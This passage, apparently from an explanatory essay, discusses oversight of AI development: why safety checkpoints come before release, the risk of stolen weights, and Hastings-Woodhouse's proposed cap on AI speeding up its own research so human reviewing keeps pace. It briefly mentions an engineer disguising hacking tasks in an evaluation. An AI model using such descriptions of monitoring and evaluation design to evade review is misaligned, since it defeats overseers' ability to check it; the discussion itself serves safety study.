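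Rockets and AI models also become dangerous at different times. A rocket is fairly harmless until someone fuels it, so a launch is a natural place for a final check. A model could cause harm while its developers are still training it or using it for their own research, and thieves could take it at any point. Most of the checkpoints in Hastings-Woodhouse's design therefore come before any public release. Nobody can recall stolen weights the way the government could recall Cutter's polio vaccine.

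AI may also leave people less time to check the work. Hastings-Woodhouse calculates that if AI systems made research thirty times faster, people might have to do thirty times as much reviewing to keep up. She proposes a fixed limit on how much a project may let AI speed up its own development. Without a limit, the staff would have to hand most of the reviewing to other models. The engineer who disguised the twenty hacking tasks, for example, would have to trust a model to interpret the answers.
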